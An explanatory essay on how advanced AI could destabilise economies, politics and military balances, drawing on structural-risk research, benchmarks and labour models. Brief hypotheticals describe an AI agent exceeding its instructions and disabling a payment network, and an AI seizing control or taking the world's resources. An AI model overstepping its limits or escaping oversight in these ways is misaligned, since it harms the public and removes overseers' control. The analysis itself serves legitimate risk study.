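# Advanced AI as a Source of Economic, Political and Military Instability

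## What instability from AI means, and how it differs from misuse, accident and rogue AI

Instability from artificial intelligence (AI) is the danger that AI changes economies, politics and the balance of military power faster than institutions can adjust. Courts, tax offices, central banks and alliances assume that next year will look roughly like this one. If that assumption fails in many places at once, the result could be a financial collapse or a war, even if every AI system involved did what its owner asked. Researchers discuss this danger under several names, including structural risk and systemic risk, but they do not always use these terms to mean the same thing.

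Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, set the threshold for a catastrophe at about a tenth of the world's population, with eventual recovery still possible. Their candidates include mass unemployment that wrecks whole economies and a cyberattack that cripples a nation's financial system. An ordinary recession falls far short of that threshold. Most of the dispute is over whether AI could make a recession, or a mishandled crisis between two armed states, grow that large.

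### Shock, destabilisation, systemic risk, resilience

A *shock* is a disturbance that arrives faster than the affected system can adjust to it. Even a large disturbance is not a shock if it arrives slowly enough. Suppose a town's only factory eliminates a few thousand jobs. If it does this over twenty years, most of the workers retire and their children find work elsewhere. If it shuts on a Friday, the workers are looking for the same forty jobs on Monday.

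An economy, a political order or a military balance is *destabilised* when it loses the ability to return to normal after a disturbance. Someone whose car breaks down usually borrows a lift, pays for the repair and is back to normal within a week. But someone with no savings may lose their job because they have no car, and then be unable to afford the repair because they have no job, a situation that waiting will not fix. Most shocks do not destabilise what they hit, so evidence that AI has caused a shock is not enough to show that it has destabilised anything.

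*Systemic risk* is the risk that a failure in one part of a system spreads through connections and disables the whole system. If one company handles card payments for every shop in a town, a fault in its software can stop sales at the bakery and the pharmacy on the same afternoon, even though nothing is wrong at either shop. Customers then queue for cash and empty the cash machine.

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines *resilience*, in short, as a society's ability to resist, absorb, adapt to and recover from a hazard in good time while keeping its essential functions going. A hospital does most of this if it loses mains power, runs on its own generator, and afterwards moves the fuse boxes out of the basement that flooded. Resilience is much harder to measure in a whole country than in a single hospital.

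### Accidents, misuse and structure

For years, most discussion of AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is the unethical use of AI. The clearest cases are those where people intend harm, such as by faking a video of a politician or turning a cheap drone into a bomb that picks its own target.

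The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that the categories of misuse and accident cover only the last link in a chain of causes, which is either the person who abused the tool or the system that malfunctioned. Remedies then target that link too, through ethics codes for engineers, limits on access and punishment for the guilty. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to examine earlier causes, especially how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Harm that arises because a technology changes people's incentives and conditions, without malice or malfunction, is called *structural risk*.

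A simple test of the distinction is to imagine a more careful or better-meaning person in place of the one closest to the harm. The original person was the problem if this change would have prevented the harm, but if a sensible replacement would have done much the same thing, the harm came from the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than finding out what set the snow moving.

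Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack because it could still strike back after suffering one, which strategists call a second-strike capability. This capability depends on hiding its submarines, its mobile missiles and the systems that carry orders. AI might make them easier to find, because it can sift far more sensor data than human analysts can. A government that suspects its rival can now locate its missiles has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it loses them, even if it only wants to be left alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI would have raised the risk of the resulting war even if the war itself involved no AI.

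The railway system of 1914 is a historical parallel. The trains ran as designed, but on one well-known reading of the origins of the First World War, their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis that many leaders saw in defensive terms into a general war.

Neither case is strong evidence that AI will cause a war. Historians still argue about the railways, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves write that the plausibility of the nuclear scenario remains to be seen. But the two cases do show that the mechanism is coherent, since no step requires a malicious actor or a malfunctioning machine. In the nuclear case, fear alone is enough, because a state that wrongly believes its submarines are visible faces the same pressure as a state whose submarines really are.

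Zwetsloot and Dafoe see similar mechanisms outside nuclear strategy. If AI helps attackers in computer networks more than defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks in advance. If AI makes large firms more efficient than small ones, markets move towards monopoly. If it makes machines a cheaper substitute for workers, employers will replace workers with machines.

Structure also influences AI, which blurs the lines between these categories. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Early commentary blamed a brittle vision system, which would make the death an accident, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their car look bad beside competitors'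 cars. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Either better engineers or different incentives might have helped.

Clarke and Whittlestone wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* after noticing that people had begun to treat structural risk as a third category alongside accidents and misuse. They see structure primarily as a perspective that can be applied to any risk, including those two. The Uber crash had structural causes but also involved some incompetence. Malicious use can have structural causes too, as when laboratories publish powerful models because careers reward publication, and someone then uses those models to mass-produce false news. The question "what share of AI risk is structural?" therefore has no good answer. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how important structural causes are to a particular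 risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

They do distinguish two groups of risks that the perspective brings into view. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. The second is risks that hardly look like AI risks but that AI helps to cause, such as the nuclear example. Most of the instability that people fear from AI is in the second group, which is one reason it is so hard to measure. If AI contributed to a bank run or a border war in 2030, its role would not be obvious.

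In the discussion beneath the post, Clarke later went further and doubted that the vocabulary was useful. He argued that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in some mixture, and that it is unclear what "mostly" incentives would mean. That seems like a good reason not to count cases by cause. But the term is still useful for cases like the nuclear one, where someone who looks only for bad intent or incompetence will find neither and may conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

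### Obedient systems and rogue ones

A *rogue agent* is an AI system that pursues its own goals against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Much AI safety research aims to prevent this. Even if that research succeeded completely and every system did what its owner asked, the owners would still want different things and react to one another.

Suppose a hundred investment funds each tell their AI system to sell early when prices start to fall. If every system obeys, the sales push prices down, the lower prices trigger more sales, and the funds together cause the crash that each was trying to avoid. Making the systems more obedient would not prevent this, because they are already following their instructions. The crash will be worse if the funds all rent the same model from the same company, because their systems will tend to sell at the same moment.

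Good AI advice might help fund managers see a crash coming. But a manager who sees it coming has more reason to sell before the others do, so foresight helps only if the funds can also bind themselves to hold back together. Armed forces face the same problem, with less law to constrain them. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. He expected the United States to build them anyway if its adversaries did and "we are at an operational disadvantage because they're operating at machine speed". States have sometimes solved such problems by agreement. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The structural argument therefore does not imply that disaster will happen,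 only that making each system safe individually will not be enough to prevent it.

The line between this kind of instability and rogue AI is still blurred. Suppose an AI agent exceeds its instructions during a security test and disables a country's payment network while that country is in a standoff with a neighbour. The direct damage might be limited to a few hours of disruption. But the government cannot tell at first whether the outage is a fault or an attack, and its response could do far more harm than the agent did. A hacker or a faulty software update could have started the same chain of events. A rogue agent is therefore one of many possible triggers of instability, and how much harm follows depends heavily on the condition of the affected society.

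Competition can also gradually produce something that looks like rogue AI. Clarke and Whittlestone point to scenarios in which capable, well-meaning people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because firms and armies that refuse to do so fall behind. The AI systems eventually control the future, without any identifiable moment of rebellion. Grey and Segerie describe a shorter route, in which pressure to deploy quickly leads developers to release systems whose goals they have not properly checked. They distinguish misuse, misalignment (systems that pursue unintended goals) and systemic risks, which need no single system to behave badly, but add that most real cases will combine these categories.

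### What European law means by systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a different meaning. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* text covers only dangers "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced such models can do. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights, and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

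The legal definition starts from the most powerful models and the harm they could cause. The older usage, familiar from banking, starts from the connections between institutions, whatever sort of product failed. An economist would call a chain of bankruptcies that began with a cheap, crude trading program a systemic event, yet it would fall outside the legal definition because nothing about it is specific to the most advanced models. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives disruptions of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes and economic security as examples, so the two meanings overlap a good deal in practice, but the older one is what matters for instability.

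### How fast the technology is moving

Advanced AI causes instability in this sense only if it brings change faster than institutions can adapt.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freelance computer work AI agents can do from start to finish. It uses 240 projects, mostly past jobs bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields ranging from architecture and product design to data analysis and game development. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the largest took over 100 hours and cost over $10,000. The agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

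In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and it scored 41.3%, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%.

That is very fast, but an automation rate of 41.3% means only that the model's output was good enough on about two in five of a fixed set of projects, not that 41.3% of freelancers have lost their work. A client who cannot tell in advance which projects the model will get right will still want someone to check. Mazeika and colleagues also left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take months to show. They left out back-end software development too, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their web platform. AI agents already did relatively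 well at software, so not all of the omissions make AI look more capable.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader and more abstract. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, builds it from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. A single benchmark can no longer separate good models once they all score near the top, so Epoch combines many benchmarks on one scale. It uses statistical methods from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. A model gets a higher score for doing well on harder tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

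In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 14 points a year after that, while models without that feature had been gaining 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.2 at 174 that November. The best score therefore rose about 12 points in the ten months after GPT-5 and about 12 more in the next five. Fitting a curve to these scores would be rash, because the margin of error on Fable 5's score alone runs from 159 to 166, and Bogaart and colleagues warn that the new record is a single data point, though it is above the earlier trend.

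High benchmark scores also overstate how much useful work models can do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, they often compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and developers sometimes train for the test. So they tried models on regular tasks at Epoch, their own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models scored 65% on average. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the capabilities index. None met Epoch's standard for its employees.

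None of these figures measures *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use. A freelance designer loses work to a model only when clients start using it instead, and how soon that happens depends on prices, habits, contracts and trust as well as the model's scores.

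## Why fast and simultaneous change could overwhelm institutions

Institutions deal with trouble all the time, and they usually cope because it arrives in manageable pieces. When a flood hits one region, engineers drive in from the others. The general argument for instability from AI is that the pieces could become too many and too close together. It has four premises:

1. AI changes many sectors within the same few years.
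2. It changes them faster than laws, training and social norms adjust.
3. The sectors depend closely on one another, so trouble in one spreads.
4. The sectors come to share the same few AI systems, so they tend to fail together.

If all four hold, institutions could face more problems at once than they can handle, including many they could easily have solved one at a time.

### How secure the premises are

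The breadth of AI's effects is the easiest part of this argument to defend. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) lists harms that AI could cause at around the same time: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Most governments assign these problems to different ministries, which helps until several ministries need emergency money at once. But breadth is dangerous mainly in combination with speed. Electricity also changed almost every sector, but over decades.

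AI agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply in thirteen months, less time than many vocational courses take. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) points out that regulators, ethics boards and legislatures often have little technical expertise, overlapping responsibilities and slow procedures. Governments may also bypass these bodies when a cyber conflict or military standoff makes action urgent.

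Existing law is sometimes adequate, though. Fraud laws already apply to someone who uses a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's account. The gap between law and technology is probably widest where an institution has implicitly relied on a task being laborious. For example, a planning office might receive 200 objections a month because each one takes an afternoon to write. If AI agents start writing them, it might receive 20,000, all legal.

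Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes the economy, politics and the military as subsystems that constantly disturb one another. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a simple example in which automation causes mass unemployment and the unemployment causes political instability. Chin also draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last with little slack. In such systems, small failures can combine into a large one even when every component appears to work as intended.

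Connections also let systems support one another. A power grid linked to its neighbours can import electricity when a plant fails, so it may have fewer small blackouts than an isolated grid, but a large enough failure can spread through the same lines. Closer connection can therefore make small failures less common and the worst ones more severe.

*Correlated failure* happens when many parts fail together because they share a supplier, a model or a way of deciding. Kilian argues that governments racing to adopt AI come to depend on a few companies, and he expects decisions to become more alike. Intelligence agencies collect far more data than their analysts can read, so they have a strong reason to let AI select what analysts look at. If analysts' reports then go back into the system as data, it will keep directing analysts to the kinds of material it selected before. An allied agency that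 uses a similar system may overlook the same things, and its agreement will look like independent confirmation.

Kilian supports this partly by calling AI systems inherently deterministic. That is an overstatement, since chatbots normally choose among likely words with some randomness, but randomness does not remove a shared leaning. If a hundred people toss coins weighted the same way, most will land the same way up. But when systems are shared, a supplier who finds a fault can sometimes repair it for everyone overnight.

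### How causes feed one another

Kilian sorts structural risks into three classes according to what comes first. One class, the *antecedent structural cause*, is a social condition that leads people to create or release a dangerous system, such as competitive pressure to release systems early. Another example, which he discusses at more length, is the custom of publishing software for anyone to use. Developers who publish a powerful model in full cannot recall it if someone later discovers a dangerous ability, and bad actors can remove its safety guardrails with a little extra training. He accepts that openness has large benefits and comes in degrees.

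In an *antecedent AI system cause*, the technology comes first and changes the society around it. Kilian describes how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system, which then generated thousands of possible chemical weapons in under six hours. Someone would still have to make the chemicals, but designing them had once required rare expertise and was now easy. His other main example is weaker. He holds that social media algorithms pushed people towards extreme content and helped to shift elections, but his support for this is largely that it is widely believed. Bales thinks disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

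The remaining class is the *deleterious feedback loop*, in which each response makes the problem worse. Kilian's example is the technological rivalry between the United States and China. China removed barriers between civilian research and its armed forces, which deepened American distrust. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips. A black market appeared, and China sped up its own chip production, which gave American officials more reason to worry. Both governments also put more public money into AI, which encouraged companies to move faster.

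Kilian admits that deciding which cause came first is a chicken-and-egg problem. The loops still deserve separate attention because a loop may continue after its original cause is removed. For example, China's new chip factories would remain even if it restored every barrier.

### An illustration with overlapping shocks

The numbers in this calculation are invented. They illustrate how overlap depends on speed and do not estimate anything about AI.

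Suppose independent shocks arrive at an average rate of r a year and each takes t years to recover from. The number in progress at any moment then follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting independent events, with mean m = r × t. The probability of exactly k shocks in progress is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (and 0! is 1). Subtracting the probabilities of none, one and two from 1 gives:

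P(three or more) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

| Shocks a year (r) | Years to recover (t) | Average number in progress (m) | Share of time with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 32% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 76% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 8% |

When shocks become four times as frequent, the share of time society spends recovering from three or more at once rises from 8% to 76%, even though no single shock is worse than before. If recovery also becomes four times as fast, the share falls back to 8%.

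Shocks can arrive together when they share a cause, such as a fault in a widely used model. Suppose they come in threes while the average stays at 0.5 shocks a year. A group of three then arrives about once every six years and lasts two years. Three or more shocks are in progress 28% of the time, compared with 8% if shocks are independent, but there are none 72% of the time, compared with 37%. Society then has longer quiet periods and worse crises, so a few calm years are weaker evidence that it is safe. At two shocks a year, grouping them in threes barely affects how often three or more overlap, but it raises the share of time with six or more from 21% to 38%.

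The formula also assumes that a society already dealing with other shocks recovers from a new one as quickly as it otherwise would, and Bales gives several reasons to doubt this. Emergencies use up money, staff and attention. At the peaks of the Covid pandemic, British health services had little capacity for anything else. Repeated disasters can also wear people down until they stop responding well. Inequality may set would-be elites against the existing ones, or let rich people buy their way out of problems that they would otherwise press governments to fix. If disinformation spreads, people may not agree on what the problem is.

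A government with limited capacity can fall steadily behind when shocks arrive too quickly. Suppose it can work on only three shocks at a time and each takes two years, so it can finish at most 1.5 a year. It can keep up with one shock every two years, despite some delays, but if two arrive each year, its backlog grows by about half a shock a year and never clears. This is destabilisation in the strict sense, since waiting no longer brings the system back to normal. Real governments can hire more people, borrow, or leave some problems alone, so the backlog would not grow forever, but how quickly they can expand matters as much as how many shocks arrive.

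### From severe disruption to lasting catastrophe

Kasirzadeh studies existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. This is much worse than catastrophe as Grey and Segerie define it, which kills about a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible. She distinguishes two ways an existential catastrophe could happen. In a *decisive* catastrophe, one abrupt event causes it, typically a superintelligent system with the wrong goal taking control of the world's resources. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller disruptions from many AI systems weaken society over years, until it collapses after an event it could once have withstood. Society may partly recover several times while becoming more fragile overall.

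Her illustration, the "perfect storm MISTER", is named for the initials of its harms (manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement). The scenario is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and few people trust what they read. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and old disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

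Each link in the scenario is believable on its own, but Kasirzadeh stipulates that they all occur together and gives no probability for the sequence. The scenario ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse possible, so it does not settle whether such a collapse would follow, which is the step that matters most for her thesis.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse could be worldwide, but it gives much less reason to think the collapse would be permanent. Covid is an awkward example here because international trade and science also helped countries recover. Her reply is stronger if she means that a worldwide collapse would leave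 no healthy region to send food, engineers or spare parts. Even then, survivors would have libraries, tools and time, so they could still recover, though it might take generations.

Bales explains more fully how the damage could last. He makes three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact and do much more damage together than they would separately, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. He calls his argument for the third claim speculative and describes three ways the catastrophe could happen. A small group could use AI to gain extreme power and keep it. Competition could push people to hand most of the important decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow or badly chosen targets. Or an AI system could seize control from a society too disorganised to stop it.

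In the first two of these, the lasting harm comes from a new order that nobody can remove, and chaos matters mainly because it weakens resistance beforehand. But a society in chaos seems a poor foundation for a permanent dictatorship. Bales answers that AI might first weaken a state, making a coup easier, and that the new rulers could then use AI to strengthen it. That is possible, but only if the chaos stops when the plotters need it to.

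He mentions only in a footnote a more direct route, which is that a society with less capacity to respond would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war. This route does not require a permanent dictatorship, and it could easily reach Grey and Segerie's threshold. The case that overlapping shocks could contribute to a catastrophe of that size is therefore much stronger than the case that they could permanently end humanity's prospects.

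Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios more generally. He argues that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes things worse, and so describes a society that slides towards disaster with little opposition. Real people strike, vote, sue and organise, and a frightening accident may lead to stricter rules that prevent the next one. But he adds that opposition can itself turn into serious conflict. He also thinks that people may react to what they expect of AI before it arrives, much as depositors who believe a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

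He makes the same criticism of Kulveit and colleagues (2025), whose *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower danger. They argue that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and government step by step, as AI takes over the work that once made human participation necessary. This could happen without a sudden advance in AI, a hostile system or a shock. Every institution might keep working and adjust smoothly to each change, while the adjustments leave people with less and less say. Spare capacity and faster recovery would help greatly against overlapping shocks but do little against this gradual loss of influence.

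### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known objection to the premise that change will be fast. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, accepting that such technologies can transform societies but expecting the transformation to take decades. In World Bank slides with the same title, Narayanan divides this process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters then use the product, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. People and organisations adapt their habits to it only later.

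If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, laws and training have time to catch up, and shocks that might have overlapped arrive years apart. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, asks whether developers can build highly general AI in a laboratory or whether it must first learn from long use in the real world. If it must, slow timelines are much easier to defend.

Some recent evidence points the other way. Meta released Muse, an AI agent that can carry out personal tasks, on 8 September 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). By 21 October, about six weeks later, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, or roughly one in forty, had set up accounts, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). Demand was so high that Zuckerberg had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg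 says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026).

Not everyone who opens a Muse account relies on the agent. According to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week some weeks after the launch. Zuckerberg later said that about 25% of the people who had set it up used it daily (Сизов, 2026). If that applies to all 10 million accounts, Muse has about 2.5 million daily users. Meta could also introduce Muse more easily than most employers or government offices could introduce a new tool, because Muse is free for most people and Meta could promote it to the 3.64 billion people who use its other apps every day.

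A commenter on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Muse looks like a candidate, although the number of accounts does not show how well it works. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised people who had moved towards their view merely because the model GPT-5 was disappointing. By the same standard, Muse's popularity alone is not a good reason to abandon their view.

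The larger problem for the objection is that people can adopt AI faster than organisations adapt to it. Muse shows that millions of people can adopt an agent within weeks, while Narayanan's last stage, in which organisations change how they work, may still take decades. This mismatch is more likely to overload institutions than if both adoption and adaptation were slow. The imaginary planning office would receive its 20,000 objections as soon as residents had agents, even if it had not changed how it works. Slow adaptation protects society only where it also delays use, as it may in a hospital that will not let an AI system prescribe drugs until someone has approved the system.

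The average rate of diffusion can also mislead when a few users matter far more than the rest. A handful of trading firms, an army or a competent group of hackers could cause a shock while most businesses still use AI only for minor tasks such as editing emails. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also argues that a change can be gradual and still be unlike any earlier one. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on electricity as a precedent, though not a reason to expect sudden shocks. Slow diffusion remains a good argument against the claim that AI will disrupt the whole economy at once, but it is a much weaker argument against the claim that several important institutions could come under strain in the same few years.

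### Stronger institutions

AI may also make institutions better at handling trouble. Bales concedes in his footnotes that governments that build AI into their services might become more capable, and that AI can help to detect phishing emails, expose disinformation and defend computer networks. He largely leaves these benefits aside because he wants to examine how things could go badly wrong. That is a reasonable way to study a danger, but it means that his paper cannot establish how likely the danger is.

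In the overlapping-shocks calculation, better institutions reduce the number of shocks or the time it takes to recover from each. If AI doubled the rate of shocks but halved the recovery time, the amount of overlap would not change. The objection could therefore be right even if AI causes a lot of trouble.

Whether recovery can speed up that much depends on what slows it down. AI can help an engineer find the fault in a damaged power station, but someone may still have to build a new transformer and deliver it by sea. A benefits office could use AI to assess a million claims overnight, but it could pay them only if parliament had already approved the money. Trust in a bank or an election result may take years to return, however good the software is.

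Slow diffusion is a problem for this objection too. If public institutions need decades to adapt to AI, they will also wait decades for much of its help. An attacker can try a new tool the day it is released, while a hospital may first have to run a tender, train its staff and check that the tool works with an old records system. Some defences avoid this delay, because a large software company can send a fix to all its customers at once. But if the law requires an officer in the planning office to read each of the 20,000 objections, buying an agent to sort them will not shorten the queue until the law changes.

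## Models of job loss, state revenue and financial crisis

The speed of automation matters separately from its extent. The simplest reason is that when workers lose jobs faster than they can find new ones, the number looking for work grows.

### Speed and unemployment

Suppose automation displaces a share a of employed workers each year, and displaced workers find jobs at a rate f. A rate of 1 means that the average search lasts a year, and a rate of 0.5 means that it lasts two. Let u be the share of the workforce that is displaced and still searching. Each year a × (1 − u) of the workforce joins this group and f × u leaves it. Displaced unemployment settles where the two flows are equal:

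u = a / (a + f)

| Displaced each year (a) | Job-finding rate (f) | Displaced unemployment (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 9% |

These figures come on top of ordinary unemployment. Displacing 1% of workers a year for fifty years affects about as many people as displacing 5% a year for ten. But if finding a new job takes a year, the slower displacement leaves 1% of the workforce between jobs at any moment, while the faster one leaves 5%. If finding a job takes two years, the faster displacement leaves 9%. In the worst case in the table, unemployment from displacement passes 8% in about four years.

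Searches would probably take longer in the fast version, because more people would be competing for the same vacancies. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. The AI applicants need no time to search, so they fill whatever openings exist. The number of openings depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. In the simulation, AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when customers buy only a little more, but has almost no effect when they buy a lot more, because firms expand.

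In the same simulation, firms stop dismissing workers once AI costs nearly as much as human labour, but people still lose out because AI fills the new openings. Someone who counted only layoffs would conclude that a was zero and see no problem, even though school leavers and people between jobs were searching for longer and longer.

The formula is true by definition, but evidence could refute the fear that a will be high while f is low. If displaced workers found new jobs as quickly during a burst of automation as before it, and did not give up looking, most of the danger shown in the table would disappear.

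### Speed and wages

Automation can also lower pay instead of causing unemployment. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this possibility in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task a human can. Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks, some of which need far more computation than others, and assume that machines can do every task whose computation needs fall below a steadily rising threshold.

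In their model, automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work left to people, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks. Which effect is stronger depends on how much capital there is, meaning machines, buildings and computers. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Workers remain scarce, and earn more than an equal amount of capital, as long as:

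K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

The right-hand side is 1 if machines can do half of all tasks and 9 if they can do 90%. Investment therefore has to grow quickly to keep workers scarce, which Korinek and Suh describe as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

Their starting values describe an economy where machines can do 61% of tasks, the ratio of capital to labor is 4.6, and workers receive two-thirds of all income. If the share of tasks machines can do rose to 82% before anyone invested more, then by their formulas output would rise by 31% and wages would fall by 64%. If the same change took decades, investment could keep up and wages could rise instead.

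They simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", machines take on 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and output and wages both grow at roughly 2%. In the "baseline AGI" scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years, and wages rise a little before collapsing. In the "aggressive" scenario, machines can do everything within five years, and wages collapse after about three. In the "bout of automation", automation starts quickly but leaves a long tail of tasks to humans. Wages also collapse in this scenario, but investment catches up, and wages start to grow again around the ninth year.

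The "bout of automation" scenario is the most relevant to instability, because wages stay very low for years even though human work never becomes obsolete. Few mortgage lenders would wait until year nine for borrowers' wages to recover.

Korinek and Suh also give a formula for an economy in which machines come ever closer to doing everything but never quite finish. Only the speed varies, so it separates speed from extent cleanly. With the values from their simulations it gives:

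| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| 20% | None, after a collapse |

Wage growth of 18% a year is far outside historical experience and follows from the assumed productivity of capital. The thresholds are not forecasts. The useful result is the general pattern, in which faster automation is better for workers until investment cannot keep pace, and then quickly becomes worse.

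The model assumes that everyone who wants work finds it, so wages fall where real firms might lay people off. It also assumes that a single representative household earns all the wages and owns all the capital, so the household grows richer even as wages collapse. The harm to real people depends on how many of them own little besides their ability to work, which the main model leaves out. The main model also lets capital move to newly automated tasks immediately. In an extension, Korinek and Suh assume instead that AI requires specialised computing equipment that takes time to build. People then keep doing automatable tasks for a while, at wages that fall as the equipment arrives.

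Automation has historically created new jobs, but Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs recombine old tasks, so a machine that can do all the tasks can do the new job too. Writing prompts for AI systems, for example, is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting, reading and revising. Their argument seems right about what machines can do, but customers may still prefer a person. Korinek and Suh accept that society might reserve some work for humans, such as that of priests and judges, and that enough of it would keep wages growing.

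The idea of a race between automation and investment would look doubtful if a country automated a large share of its work with little new investment and wages still rose. The scenarios of permanent collapse are harder to test in advance because they depend on whether some human tasks will stay beyond machines' abilities, which nobody knows yet.

### Whether to slow it down

In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, a government could keep wages growing by holding back automation, but the economy would eventually forgo almost all of the output it could have had.

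*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models a new technology that reduces pay in some occupations and eventually raises it everywhere else, while workers leave the affected occupations at a constant rate. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of American workers in routine jobs, which are the easiest to automate, left those jobs each year. At that rate, about three-quarters would still be there after ten years. This rate differs from f in the unemployment formula because these workers still have jobs, at lower pay. Their incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and took until about 2025 to recover.

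Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best response would have been a tax on automation of 7.5–10% for the first decade, followed by a gradual phase-out. They find no gain from slowing progress in the technology. A small tax discourages only uses of a machine that were barely worthwhile and raises money the government can share out, whereas slower progress makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue. So a person can consistently favour a temporary tax on automation and oppose a slowdown in research, at least when the only aim is to protect workers' incomes.

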